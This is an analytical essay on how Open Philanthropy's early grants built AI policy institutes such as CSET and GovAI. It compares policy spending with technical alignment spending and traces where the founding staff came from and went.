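CSET's founding money was longtermist, because it came from Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. The staff are harder to classify. According to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, Matheny had once worked at FHI, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively. Helen Toner, the first director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy and had been an affiliate of GovAI. Most of the other founders named on the grant page had worked in government, security scholarship or business. Open Philanthropy called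 the team's advice "safety-conscious" but did not claim that these founders shared its reasons.

CSET's subject matter was that of a security think tank. An official with no interest in the far future could support everything in its stated mission, which must have helped it recruit staff from the intelligence services and get a hearing in Congress. For the same reason, the mission statement is almost no evidence of the donor's motive for the grant.

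### The donor's reservations

Open Philanthropy published several doubts about the grant alongside its reasons for making it. It thought the grant might be premature, because useful advice about emerging technology is hard to give and people still understood little about the effects of advanced AI. Like any new organisation, CSET would also face unforeseen problems. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET would encourage governments to regulate too early and do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It accepted this risk because it believed that CSET shared its caution.

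The fear of early regulation is awkward for a grant meant to advise officials. Officials can't use advice on a subject they are ignoring, and once they take an interest, the adviser can't control what they do. CSET's *Funding Policy* may help a little, since it commits the centre not to lobby for specific actions, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. Officials could still write poor regulations after reading a careful report.

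It is hard to say whether this fear came true, because people disagree about which government measures were premature. Those who consider American export controls on AI chips a mistake, for example, will judge CSET's part in them differently from those who consider them overdue. CSET had four years to hire staff and meet officials before extreme AI risk became daily news in 2023, so 2019 no longer looks too early to have started, though CSET's advice could still have been poor.

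Open Philanthropy's last reservation was about its reliance on Matheny, whose leadership contributed substantially to the case for the grant. If he left, it said, it would need to reconsider both its support for CSET and its agreement with the centre's plans. Matheny was also important to Founders Pledge, which recommended CSET mainly for its organisational strength, especially his abilities. But Founders Pledge relied partly on Open Philanthropy's judgement and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, so its recommendation adds little independent evidence.

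### After Matheny

Matheny left for the government in March 2021. The sequence of events was as follows:

- In January 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $8 million for general support and still described Matheny as its leader.
- On 8 March CSET announced on Twitter that he was joining the White House. Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that he would hold posts at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.
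- Murdick took over. CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick* gives his title as interim director, and he later became director.
- In August 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $38.92 million over three years, again for general support.

The donor may have reconsidered the grant that spring and been satisfied with CSET, but the public notice, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, does not mention a review. It names neither Matheny nor Murdick, and describes the money as an addition to the original support. Open Philanthropy's own page again lists Muehlhauser as the investigator, so the person best placed to remember the reservation handled the renewal.

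Matheny's departure did not reduce the funding. The August grant was about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year for the first grant. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the August grant supplemented the first, which still had more than two years to run.

The director's departure might have mattered less by then. In 2019 the donor had little to judge except the founders' reputations. When CSET announced the renewal, it had more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports, and several former colleagues already worked in government. The donor had listed his departure as a risk, but it could also be seen as a result the donor had paid for, since one of CSET's original goals was to prepare people for important policy posts and he had just obtained one.

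Murdick favoured a still simpler explanation. He told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first funding was "basically a risk" and the new grant was "validation" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). He had an obvious interest in that view. The renewal is good evidence that the donor, which knew more about CSET's work than most outsiders, was satisfied. It is weaker evidence that any government decision improved, especially since the donor does not require strong evidence before it makes a grant.

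There is also a small puzzle in the accounts. CSET said that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, while the donor's own figure is $38.92 million. The difference is $3.08 million. CSET cannot simply have added the two grants of 2021, because together they come to $46.92 million. It may have included a smaller award or a sum that the donor recorded elsewhere, but neither announcement contains a breakdown. The donor's three published awards add up as follows, in millions of dollars:

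55 + 8 + 38.92 = 101.92

With CSET's figure for the renewal, the total would be $105 million. Either total is consistent with CSET's statement that its funding from 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million, and The Hoya described the renewal as a third round, which matches the donor's list. The $42 million and $38.92 million figures are therefore almost certainly for the same renewal, and adding them would count most of it twice.

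Other donors gave much less in these years. The largest early example is the Hewlett Foundation's grant of $2 million over 24 months, which its *Georgetown University* dates to November 2019. It paid for a programme on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Hewlett had its own reasons for supporting this work, so its grant clearly added money from outside the longtermist circle, though only a small amount.

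### Money and leadership in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 renewal was meant to last through 2025, and by then CSET had a wider range of donors. CSET's annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org as its largest donors, each at $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation were among those who gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Open Philanthropy is not on the list under its old or new name.

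That absence may not mean a break, because the list covers gifts made in 2025 and CSET could still have been spending an earlier award. Over the centre's whole life, Open Philanthropy remains by far its main source of money and is the only donor that CSET lists at $10 million or more.

CSET's broader list of donors creates other conflicts of interest. The centre has studied AI chips since its early years, and its donors in 2025 included Nvidia, which designs them, Google's charitable arm and the defence contractor Leidos. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, too little to matter much to a centre of this size. CSET requires its staff to disclose outside interests and says it accepts money only from donors who respect its independence. Danzig was also a small donor in 2025, six years after his report helped to justify the founding grant.

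Murdick stepped down in 2025 and now works at Georgetown on the use of AI in education, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. Toner succeeded him on 2 September, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. Toner was one of the founders with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, which made no listed gift in the year she took over.

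Helen Toner inherited an organisation about as large as it had been four years earlier. CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People’s Voice* quotes an interview in which she spoke of a "50-person team". Most of the growth therefore came in the first three years, while the founding grant was new.

Toner's plans for 2026 combine Washington's concerns with the founding donor's. After a strategic review, CSET chose to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, military uses of AI, data about scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced systems. In April 2025 it had held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, a title that fits poorly with Danzig's warning. That summer it held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, a subject much closer to Open Philanthropy's original fears.

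Before her promotion, Toner also ran what CSET calls a "multimillion dollar technical grantmaking function", through which the policy institute paid for technical research. One recipient was a Stanford laboratory that studied how to measure the reliability of machine-learning systems. Since Open Philanthropy supplied most of CSET's money, some of its policy funding probably went to computer scientists. Classifying every grant by its first recipient would count that money as policy spending.

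## Grant records: whether money moved from technical research to policy

The fullest record of Open Philanthropy's early spending on AI policy is a footnote to Muehlhauser's December 2020 post. He listed 37 grants Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and estimated how much of each supported governance work. He put the share above 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for eleven. He chose these cut-offs for convenience, called the estimates guesses, and said they had no official role in budgeting.

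Of the 22 mostly-governance grants, Open Philanthropy made one in 2016, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 and fourteen in 2020. The number of grants rose sharply in 2020, but the dollar total rose sharply a year earlier, because the one grant in 2019 was the $55 million for CSET. Muehlhauser said that spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time his staff had and especially on which opportunities they found.

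### Policy and technical grants compared

Twelve of the 22 grants total $60.2 million. The totals below leave out the other ten, seven of which supported one named person's work, so they understate policy spending, though probably by a modest amount. Apart from CSET's, the included grants average about $477,000. Ten more of that size would add $4.8 million and reduce CSET's share from 91% to about 85%.

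For technical research, *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, has most of Open Philanthropy's awards. From 2017 to 2020 they include:

- $13.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that dates from 2000 and studies alignment
- $4.6 million for the 2019 and 2020 classes of a fellowship for machine-learning researchers
- $3.1 million for Ought, another nonprofit working on AI safety
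- $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms
- $1.4 million for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers, to help Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)

The comparison starts in 2017. In the two years before that, Open Philanthropy made only one mostly-governance grant, while its largest grant in the field went to Russell's centre. These are the totals by year of award, in millions of dollars:

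| Year | Policy | Policy without CSET | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| 2020 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Total | 60.2 | 5.2 | 25.1 |

Over the four years, policy received more than twice as much as technical research, but excluding CSET, technical research received almost five times as much as policy. Policy's small lead in 2018 is probably not real, because the technical column omits funding for the seven researchers in the first fellowship class. A combined total of only about $300,000 for them would put technical research ahead, and eight fellows shared $2.3 million the following year.

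The technical column also depends heavily on one recipient, MIRI, which received over half the money. Its $7.7 million award accounts for the entire rise between 2019 and 2020. Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and not one of Open Philanthropy's usual donors, supplied $1.46 million of that award.

Totals by award year exaggerate the jump in 2019, since CSET had five years to spend its grant. The next table spreads each award evenly over its stated term, starting with the year of the award. Grants without a stated term appear in a single year, and the 2019 fellows are assumed to have had the same five-year term as the 2020 class. Figures are in millions of dollars.

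| Year | Policy | Policy without CSET | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 2018 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 11.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 2020 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

When CSET's money is spread over the years of its grant instead of counted by date of award, policy's lead over technical research in 2019 shrinks from almost nine to one to about two and a half to one. The same change puts policy ahead in 2020, when technical research leads by date of award. Without CSET, technical research is ahead in every year, so this donor's apparent shift to policy in 2019 reflects the single decision to fund CSET.

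Technical funding rose when CSET's funding began. On the spread-out figures, it more than doubled between 2018 and 2019 and rose again in 2020. If Open Philanthropy had paid for CSET by cutting alignment research, the cuts should appear in 2019 and 2020.

### The grants that fit neither column

The tables omit the fifteen grants that Muehlhauser put below 90%, and one of these is large enough to change the picture. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Muehlhauser placed its governance share between 35% and 90%:

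0.35 × $30 million = $10.5 million

0.90 × $30 million = $27 million

The lower figure is twice the combined value of the eleven smaller policy grants in the totals, and the $16.5 million gap between the two figures is about three times that value.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from their partnership, including the chance to influence how the laboratory handled safety and governance, and less from what the money would pay for. Because OpenAI could spend the grant on engineers, classifying such grants by use would put most of the money under technical work, though it might mostly count as governance if classified by purpose.

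The choice affects the trend as well as the totals. Governance accounts for between $3.5 million and $9 million of each year's payment, which leaves $1 million to $6.5 million for everything else. If all of the remainder paid for technical safety research, technical spending was between $5.4 million and $10.9 million in 2019, compared with $7.8 million in 2020. That assumption is generous, since general support can also pay for building more capable systems. Even so, technical spending could have grown by as much as $2.4 million or fallen by as much as $3.1 million, depending on the governance share, which Muehlhauser guessed in a footnote.

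A fall of $3.1 million is the best evidence for redirection in the grant records, but it is not very strong, because Open Philanthropy had scheduled the end of its OpenAI grant almost two years before it funded CSET. Still, it could have found another technical project of similar size for 2020, and on the higher estimate it did not.

FHI's grants are harder to classify as technical or policy funding. GovAI's annual report for 2018 cited £13.3 million for FHI, and Muehlhauser put the governance share of that year's renewal below 35%, so at most about £4.7 million went to governance. He gave no lower limit. The rest can't simply be counted as technical funding, because FHI worked on several kinds of catastrophic risk and Muehlhauser said the share for AI governance was typically unknown.

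This makes GovAI's early budget almost impossible to reconstruct. Open Philanthropy's grants specifically for Dafoe's group were small: about $300,000 to Yale in 2017, $429,770 to Oxford in 2018 and $450,000 in May 2020. They total roughly $1.2 million, while CSET's founding grant was more than forty times as large. If just a tenth of FHI's renewal reached the governance researchers, they received more from it than from all three grants combined.

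The recipient's name can also mislead. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, the 2020 grant went through BERI and was to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. BERI also handled money for CHAI, so someone who sorted grants by recipient might count GovAI's as technical. Around the same time, Open Philanthropy granted the Centre for Effective Altruism $180,000 to support Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, and filed the grant under building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser's list does not include it. The grant may have had little to do with AI policy, but its category does not show whether it did.

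GovAI's funding became easier to follow, and much larger, after it left Oxford. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded it $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. The EA Forum entry on GovAI lists Open Philanthropy's total funding as nearly $3 million by July 2022. That matches the sum of the 2020 and 2021 awards, so it excludes the Yale grant, the 2018 grant to Oxford and anything that reached the group through FHI.

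### Grants to existing think tanks

At least ten of the fourteen policy grants made in 2020 went to organisations that already existed and had other work, including CNAS, the Wilson Center, Stanford's CISAC and RAND. Most of that year's policy grants therefore did not help to found new organisations.

The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, ran seminars on AI for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. In 2018, Open Philanthropy granted it $400,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, which reproduces the donor's text. Open Philanthropy added $368,440 in February 2020 and $496,540 that June, bringing the total to almost $1.3 million. It hoped the seminars would inform decisions and help it to "identify and empower" influential people.

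Good Ventures also hoped to "raise the salience" of AI policy in Washington, according to its *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*. This is hard to reconcile with the fear, in its reservations about CSET, that drawing attention to AI might do harm. Good Ventures may have thought that a closely argued seminar would attract safer attention than a public campaign. Its *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* omits the phrase and refers only to informing discussions and decisions, but such a small difference in wording is weak evidence that Good Ventures had changed its mind.

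Other awards were smaller still. Open Philanthropy gave the World Economic Forum $50,000 for a workshop. CNAS received four grants by the end of 2020, two for Danzig and two for Paul Scharre, who wrote about military AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* records an award of $116,744 in October 2020, enough to fund a project but not a department. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a much larger grant in July 2022, of $5,149,398 over three years.

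In this part of the field, the grants are less likely to have drawn people away from technical research. Without the money, the Wilson Center would presumably have held seminars on another subject rather than studied how to align neural networks. The money itself could have gone to technical research, since Open Philanthropy was free to spend it on a computer scientist.

### Why so little went to advocacy

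Hardly any of the 22 grants paid someone to campaign for a particular law. Muehlhauser's explanation was sign uncertainty. A funder can also judge the $1 million grant in his example by the price of each unit of benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the grant produces 100 units of benefit, and *q* the chance that it does 100 units of harm. The price of one expected unit of benefit is then:

$1,000,000 ÷ (100 × (*p* − *q*)) = $10,000 ÷ (*p* − *q*)

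For a grant with a 40% chance of success, Open Philanthropy put the price per unit of benefit at $25,000 if the grant could do no harm and $50,000 if it had a 20% chance of doing harm. At a 30% chance of harm, the price is $100,000, and at 40% the grant has no expected benefit. A funder who will pay up to $40,000 per unit would accept the harmless grant and reject the others. Open Philanthropy used this kind of threshold, but in 2020 it was still deciding where to set it for longtermist grants.

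"Hits-based" giving came to exclude most advocacy because donors can tolerate many grants that do nothing, but a campaign that wins the wrong rule cancels part of another grant's success.

Open Philanthropy made exceptions for goals it had come to believe in. One was to make more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave safely, a difficulty engineers call the problem of assurance. Open Philanthropy paid WestExec, a Washington consulting firm, $540,000 for a report on assurance in machine learning. But in 2020 it had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations about their effects kept changing.

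Muehlhauser later wrote that his team had struggled from the start to find enough good grants to make in AI governance. Very few longtermists had the right skills, and most of the money had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists at all. The team could not easily choose among these people because it did not know which policies it wanted them to pursue. If a proposal fell below the funding threshold, he preferred to spend the money on something better, perhaps in another cause, or to save it.

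A serious objection to this reasoning is that it favours research by default. A funder who doubts every goal will always find it safer to commission another study, yet studies can do harm too. If the funder does nothing, other people will write the rules, so it should compare advocacy with that outcome rather than assume inaction is harmless. The research may also never settle the doubts that justified it. Muehlhauser admitted that, after hundreds of hours of discussion, experienced people in the field agreed on very little, possibly less than they had a few years before.

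Muehlhauser had a partial reply, which was that Open Philanthropy could spend large sums on a goal without a consensus, as long as it was convinced itself. A policy researcher who debated the point with him thought nearly everyone could already accept some goals, such as equipping officials to make good decisions in a crisis. Muehlhauser answered that people disagreed even about this, though some of them considered it unimportant rather than harmful. If the main objection is that such goals are unimportant, uncertainty about whether they would do good or harm can't be the whole reason for holding back.

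His post opened with a case from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a study of what might happen to nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. One of the researchers, Ash Carter, helped to draft it. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve. It is a good argument for paying experts in advance but a poor one for waiting, because the researchers knew what they wanted, worked with the senators' staff to write it into law, and met few people in Washington who saw any possible benefit in loose warheads.

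### Smaller funders

The other longtermist funders were too small to change the comparison, and most of the grants on record went to technical work. FLI's $10 million from Musk had paid mainly for technical projects. Open Philanthropy then gave FLI a grant in each year from 2015 to 2018, and Muehlhauser put the governance share of all four below 35%.

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017. In August 2019 his grantmaking moved from BERI to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund. The larger awards in *Timeline of AI safety* include BERI's grants to MIRI of $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020. An EA Forum entry says the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given GovAI over $600,000 by July 2022, but it cites only grant rounds from 2021, after the founding period.

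Effective Altruism Funds pools donations from many people. Its Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants to individuals, announcing about $1.8 million in 2019 and $1.4 million in 2020 across all its causes. Only part of this went to AI, and even the full $3.2 million is less than 6% of CSET's founding grant. GovAI received over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, and the EA Forum cites a July 2021 grant round for this amount.

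Some of this money was certainly new. Tallinn promised in February 2020 to give at least $2 million a year until 2024, and more if the price of the cryptocurrency ether rose. The price rose, and in 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed over $19 million from Tallinn and a few others. The price rise was unrelated to whether Open Philanthropy preferred think tanks to laboratories.

### The verdict on money

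Policy funding appears to have been added to technical funding rather than taken from it. Technical awards continued on a similar or larger scale after CSET opened, and those made in 2021 were larger still. In January 2021, the same month it gave CSET a further $8 million, Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI $11.4 million over five years. That November it gave $9.4 million to Redwood Research, a new alignment group.

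The donor's staff had also divided the work. Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant, while Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* lists Dewey as the investigator for that technical award. Time Muehlhauser spent on CSET therefore did not necessarily reduce the time available for the CHAI grant. Technical and policy grants were more likely to compete directly where a committee set the amounts, as it did in 2020 for both MIRI and GovAI, when MIRI received seventeen times as much as GovAI.

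Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* now describes the funder's early years as a time of building institutions and supporting talent, which covers both technical research and policy. This is weak evidence, since few funders would say they had sacrificed one kind of work for another. Better evidence is that Muehlhauser had enough money but too few good proposals. When he turned one down, alignment research was only one of many places the money could go.

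But rising technical grants do not prove that policy grants took no money from technical research. Open Philanthropy might otherwise have given part of CSET's $55 million to Redwood's predecessors or to a laboratory that never opened. The records list only the grants it made, so they omit the applications it refused, the ideas its staff never had time to pursue, and the researchers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

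The funding records are also incomplete. Open Philanthropy follows its own rules about which grants to publish, and its database leaves out what OpenAI and DeepMind spent on safety from their own budgets. A grant to a policy institute can also pay for technical work, as when CSET used some of its funds to pay computer scientists. The grant totals for technical research and policy both exclude donors' investments, such as Moskovitz's share of the $124 million that investors put into Anthropic in 2021. Former OpenAI staff founded the company to build tools for understanding AI systems.

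## Career records: where the staff came from and where they went

A donor can fund technical research and policy work in the same year, but a researcher who takes a full-time policy job has to give up most of her technical work. If GovAI and CSET hired from alignment research, their staff's biographies should show earlier work in that field.

The table below covers 19 founders and early staff. The first seven appear as staff or authors in GovAI's report for 2018. The other twelve come from CSET. Six were founders, and six were research or data staff in 2020 who were still listed on the centre's team page in mid-2026. The table includes only people whose background and later post are documented. This rule favours prominent people and, at CSET, people who stayed, so the last column is a poor guide to where a typical employee went next.

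Most of the CSET entries combine two sources. LittleSis' database entry *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University* reproduces the centre's staff biographies from about mid-2020, and CSET's *Our Team* lists its current staff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* gives Dafoe's present job, and GovAI's list of directors gives Ding's.

| Person | Training | Job before | Role | Later post |
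|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Professor at Yale | GovAI founding director | Google DeepMind |
| Ben Garfinkel | Doctoral study at Oxford | Yale research group on AI politics | GovAI researcher | Director of GovAI |
| Jade Leung | Doctorate on the politics of new technologies | Doctoral student | GovAI researcher and project manager | Left in 2020, remained an affiliate |
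| Jeffrey Ding | International relations | State Department, Hong Kong legislature | GovAI China lead | George Washington University |
| Carrick Flynn | Law, economics | Public-interest groups in several countries | GovAI founding assistant director | CSET |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Political science, international relations | OpenAI policy analyst | GovAI and CSET researcher | Horizon Institute for Public Service |
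| Miles Brundage | Science and technology policy | Doctoral student | FHI researcher | OpenAI |
| Jason Matheny | Applied economics, public health | Director of IARPA | CSET founding director | White House |
| Dewey Murdick | Engineering physics | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | CSET director of data science | Director of CSET |
| Helen Toner | Chemical engineering, languages | Open Philanthropy | CSET director of strategy | Executive director of CSET |
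| William Hannas | East Asian languages | CIA | CSET lead analyst | Same post |
| Ben Buchanan | War studies | Georgetown teacher | Director of CSET's cyber and AI project | White House |
| Michael Sulmeyer | War studies, law | Harvard cyber project | CSET senior fellow | Georgetown affiliate of CSET |
| Igor Mikolic-Torreira | Mathematics | RAND | CSET director of analysis | Non-resident scholar at CSET |
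| Catherine Aiken | Political science | University of Maryland | CSET survey specialist | CSET director of data science and research |
| Ben Murphy | East Asian studies | CIA | CSET translation lead | CSET translation manager |
| Rebecca Gelles | Computer science | University of Maryland | CSET data scientist | CSET machine-learning engineer |
| Daniel Chou | Computer science, mathematics | Government contractor | CSET data scientist | Same post |
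| Huey-Meei Chang | Statistics | Chinese teacher on government contracts | CSET research analyst | CSET senior China specialist |

None of the 19 staff came from technical alignment research. Seven had studied politics, international relations or war. Six had degrees in mathematics, computing, statistics or engineering, but they came from places such as RAND, a philanthropy and a government contractor. Gelles, for example, had done research on computer security.

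CSET's whole staff page is a fairer test because it includes junior people. In 2020 CSET had 57 staff and fellows. Nine had worked for American intelligence agencies, seven had law degrees, and at least ten had studied China or worked on it. Only one, Tim Rudner, listed AI safety as a research subject. He was a non-resident fellow still finishing a computer science doctorate at Oxford, so he worked for CSET part-time at most. Even the people who came from AI companies had mostly done policy work there. Zwetsloot and Michael Page had advised OpenAI on policy, and CSET describes Tim Hwang as Google's former global policy lead on AI.

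Staff biographies are short and incomplete. Matheny's, for example, lists work at "Oxford University" without naming FHI. Someone else may have left out a few months of alignment research, but people are much less likely to omit the main job they had just left, especially at a centre keen to show technical expertise.

Some technical researchers worked with GovAI without taking jobs there. Owain Evans of FHI helped write the survey of AI experts that Dafoe used in his agenda. In 2020, Jan Leike of OpenAI worked with GovAI's staff on two pieces about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which required researchers to describe the possible effects of their work on society.

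It is harder to rule out that AI governance drew people away from alignment work if they had not yet settled on a field. Ashwin Acharya had a physics degree and had been a trader at Alameda Research before he studied AI arms races, visited CSET and accepted a research post at Oxford. With that training, he could perhaps have learned machine learning and worked on alignment instead, but his career record doesn't show whether he would have.

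### How the institutes found people

GovAI and CSET both advertised within the effective altruism movement. One channel was 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It interviewed Dafoe in 2018, Toner in 2019, and Garfinkel and Ding in 2020.

The interview with Toner, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), also advertised jobs. It linked to CSET's vacancies and to a job board with 70 openings in AI strategy and governance. By then the charity had published guides to building expertise in American AI policy and to becoming a China specialist. Brian Tse, who co-wrote the China guide, became a policy affiliate of GovAI the same year.

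Robert Wiblin, who hosted the interview, believed that such advice influenced people's career choices. A year earlier the charity had promoted careers in operations management, the work of running a nonprofit's offices, hiring and budgets. He said that so many people had entered the field that competition for jobs had increased. He gave no figures and was judging his own work. But if some listeners changed their plans to pursue operations jobs, others may have done so to pursue policy jobs, including some who might otherwise have chosen alignment. The charity's guests did not all steer listeners in the same direction. Garfinkel criticised several classic arguments about AI risk in his interview, but according to GovAI's summary he still described both governance and safety work as very valuable.

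GovAI's staff also spoke at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series. GovAI counted six talks in 2018. Its report for 2019 lists four more at these and related conferences, on subjects such as sharing the benefits of AI and coordinating with China. Neither institute published how many recruits came from talks or podcasts.

In 2018 Zwetsloot wrote a reading list on AI and international security for people new to both subjects, people from international relations who wanted to work on AI, and people from AI interested in international relations. It is the clearest invitation to technical people in GovAI's early papers, but it was an invitation to read, which a machine-learning researcher could do without changing jobs.

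The GovAI Fellowship offered newcomers a more direct way in. With more than 250 applicants for five places in 2019, its first year, GovAI accepted at most 2% of them. In 2020 it took seven fellows and gave an acceptance rate of about 5%, which implies roughly 140 applicants:

7 ÷ 0.05 = 140

Applications had apparently fallen by over 40%. GovAI did not explain the fall. It may have advertised less widely, or counted applications differently.

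GovAI's annual reports give the number of fellows in each year but not their names, so the twelve can't be traced to later jobs from these reports. The affiliates are a rough substitute, and by the end of 2020 they included people at OpenAI, DeepMind, CSET, GitHub and Cornell. Two of them, Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI and Peter Cihon at GitHub, had written papers for GovAI the year before, though the reports don't list either as a fellow.

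The later careers of rejected applicants would be just as useful for judging redirection. GovAI turned away at least 245 people who wanted to try governance research in the summer of 2019. Governance and alignment were competing for the same newcomers if many of these applicants went into alignment instead, but not if most returned to law or political science.

### Three careers

Before joining CSET, Helen Toner advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI at Open Philanthropy, CSET's main donor. She had studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, learning Mandarin and studying Chinese AI. That year she was also a lead co-author of *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm.

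By July 2019 she had spent six to nine months helping to set up CSET. A few weeks earlier she had testified to a commission that Congress created to examine the risks of dealing with China. She told Wiblin that she took many of her answers from her colleagues' draft reports. She mainly told the commissioners that a country can't hope to keep AI within its borders the way it can a rocket or an aircraft, because researchers share nearly all their findings openly. She recommended testing any proposal about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and checking whether the proposal still made sense.

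Toner had a degree in engineering but was already a policy specialist when CSET hired her from Open Philanthropy, where she was an analyst. Her move therefore took no one away from alignment research. She later took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown and served on OpenAI's board before becoming CSET's head, according to CSET and ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025).

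Remco Zwetsloot came from political science. His entry in The Org, a career directory, lists him as a graduate research assistant at Yale and Oxford from 2015 to 2018, a policy analyst at OpenAI in 2018 and a CSET fellow from 2019. For a time he held several positions at once. His Lawfare page describes him as a doctoral student at Yale, a research fellow at Georgetown and an affiliate of GovAI.

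At CSET he studied where AI researchers come from and whether they stay in America. He and a colleague reported that over 80% of international students who earned American doctorates in AI stayed in the country for at least five years, and he argued against banning Chinese science students. Almost all the work CSET lists for him is about talent, immigration and the supply of chips. He then became a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. CSIS announced the post as a "trustee fellow" position at CSIS, although The Org lists that title under CSET.

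Since 2022 Zwetsloot has led the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which he co-founded to prepare people for policy work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. His career fits the field-building argument very well, since the early institutes trained him and he now trains others. It also fits addition better than redirection, because he had studied international relations before he worked on AI and his job at OpenAI was in policy.

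Miles Brundage moved from FHI to OpenAI. He studied science and technology policy at Arizona State University and then worked at FHI, where he led *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report that more than 50 news outlets covered. He also wrote a paper for the European Parliament making a case for cautious optimism about AI. By 2019 GovAI was listing him under both GovAI and OpenAI. At OpenAI he co-wrote the announcement of the language model GPT-2 and a paper arguing that AI companies need to cooperate on safety. In 2020 he led a 59-author report on how outsiders could check AI companies' claims. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving to research AI policy independently.

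Brundage worked on policy at both places, so his move didn't reduce the number of people working on alignment, though Oxford's governance group lost a senior researcher. Dafoe made a similar move to DeepMind, where he now directs "Frontier Safety and Governance". Because that title covers safety as well as policy, he has come closest of anyone in the table to crossing between the fields, in his case towards safety. However, his present work may have more to do with company rules than with alignment research.

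### Overlapping posts

Many people in this circle held two positions at once. In 2020 Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director and a non-resident fellow at CSET. Tantum Collins worked on research and strategy at DeepMind and was affiliated with both institutes. Matthew Daniels was a senior fellow at CSET while advising the Secretary of Defense's office on space and AI. Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, while running CSET.

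The donor, Open Philanthropy, had other close ties to the institutes besides Toner. Garfinkel wrote internal papers on the arguments about AI risk in 2019, and GovAI said it had shared many of them with Open Philanthropy. Wiblin disclosed that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours, so the same donor helped pay for the new jobs and for advice that recommended them.

These arrangements can bias judgement without anyone acting in bad faith. If a CSET report considers whether AI companies should need a licence, an adviser from OpenAI may know better than anyone else how one would work, but his employer would have to pay for it. A researcher who hopes for a job at DeepMind or another grant from Open Philanthropy may also hesitate to criticise that organisation. CSET disclosed its fellows' other jobs in their biographies, which helps readers who check them but not officials who only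 hear the advice.

The usual reply is that a new field has few qualified people, and most of them will know each other. There is some truth to this. Toner recalled that when CSET's founders described their plan for a whole organisation on new technology and security, people asked whether they meant four people. Few Americans in 2019 understood both machine learning and the Pentagon, and a rule against anyone with ties to an AI company would have excluded some of the best-informed people.

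A shortage of qualified people is a better excuse for hiring choices than for letting one person hold posts at two organisations. CSET could have interviewed Clark about OpenAI without making him a fellow. The excuse also weakens as the field grows. By 2025 Toner could point to a huge effort on technology and security at RAND and to other think tanks that had adopted CSET's methods, yet she and Ding sit on GovAI's board. GovAI now has many more people to choose from, though nonprofits often recruit directors from friendly organisations, and experienced directors may be useful.

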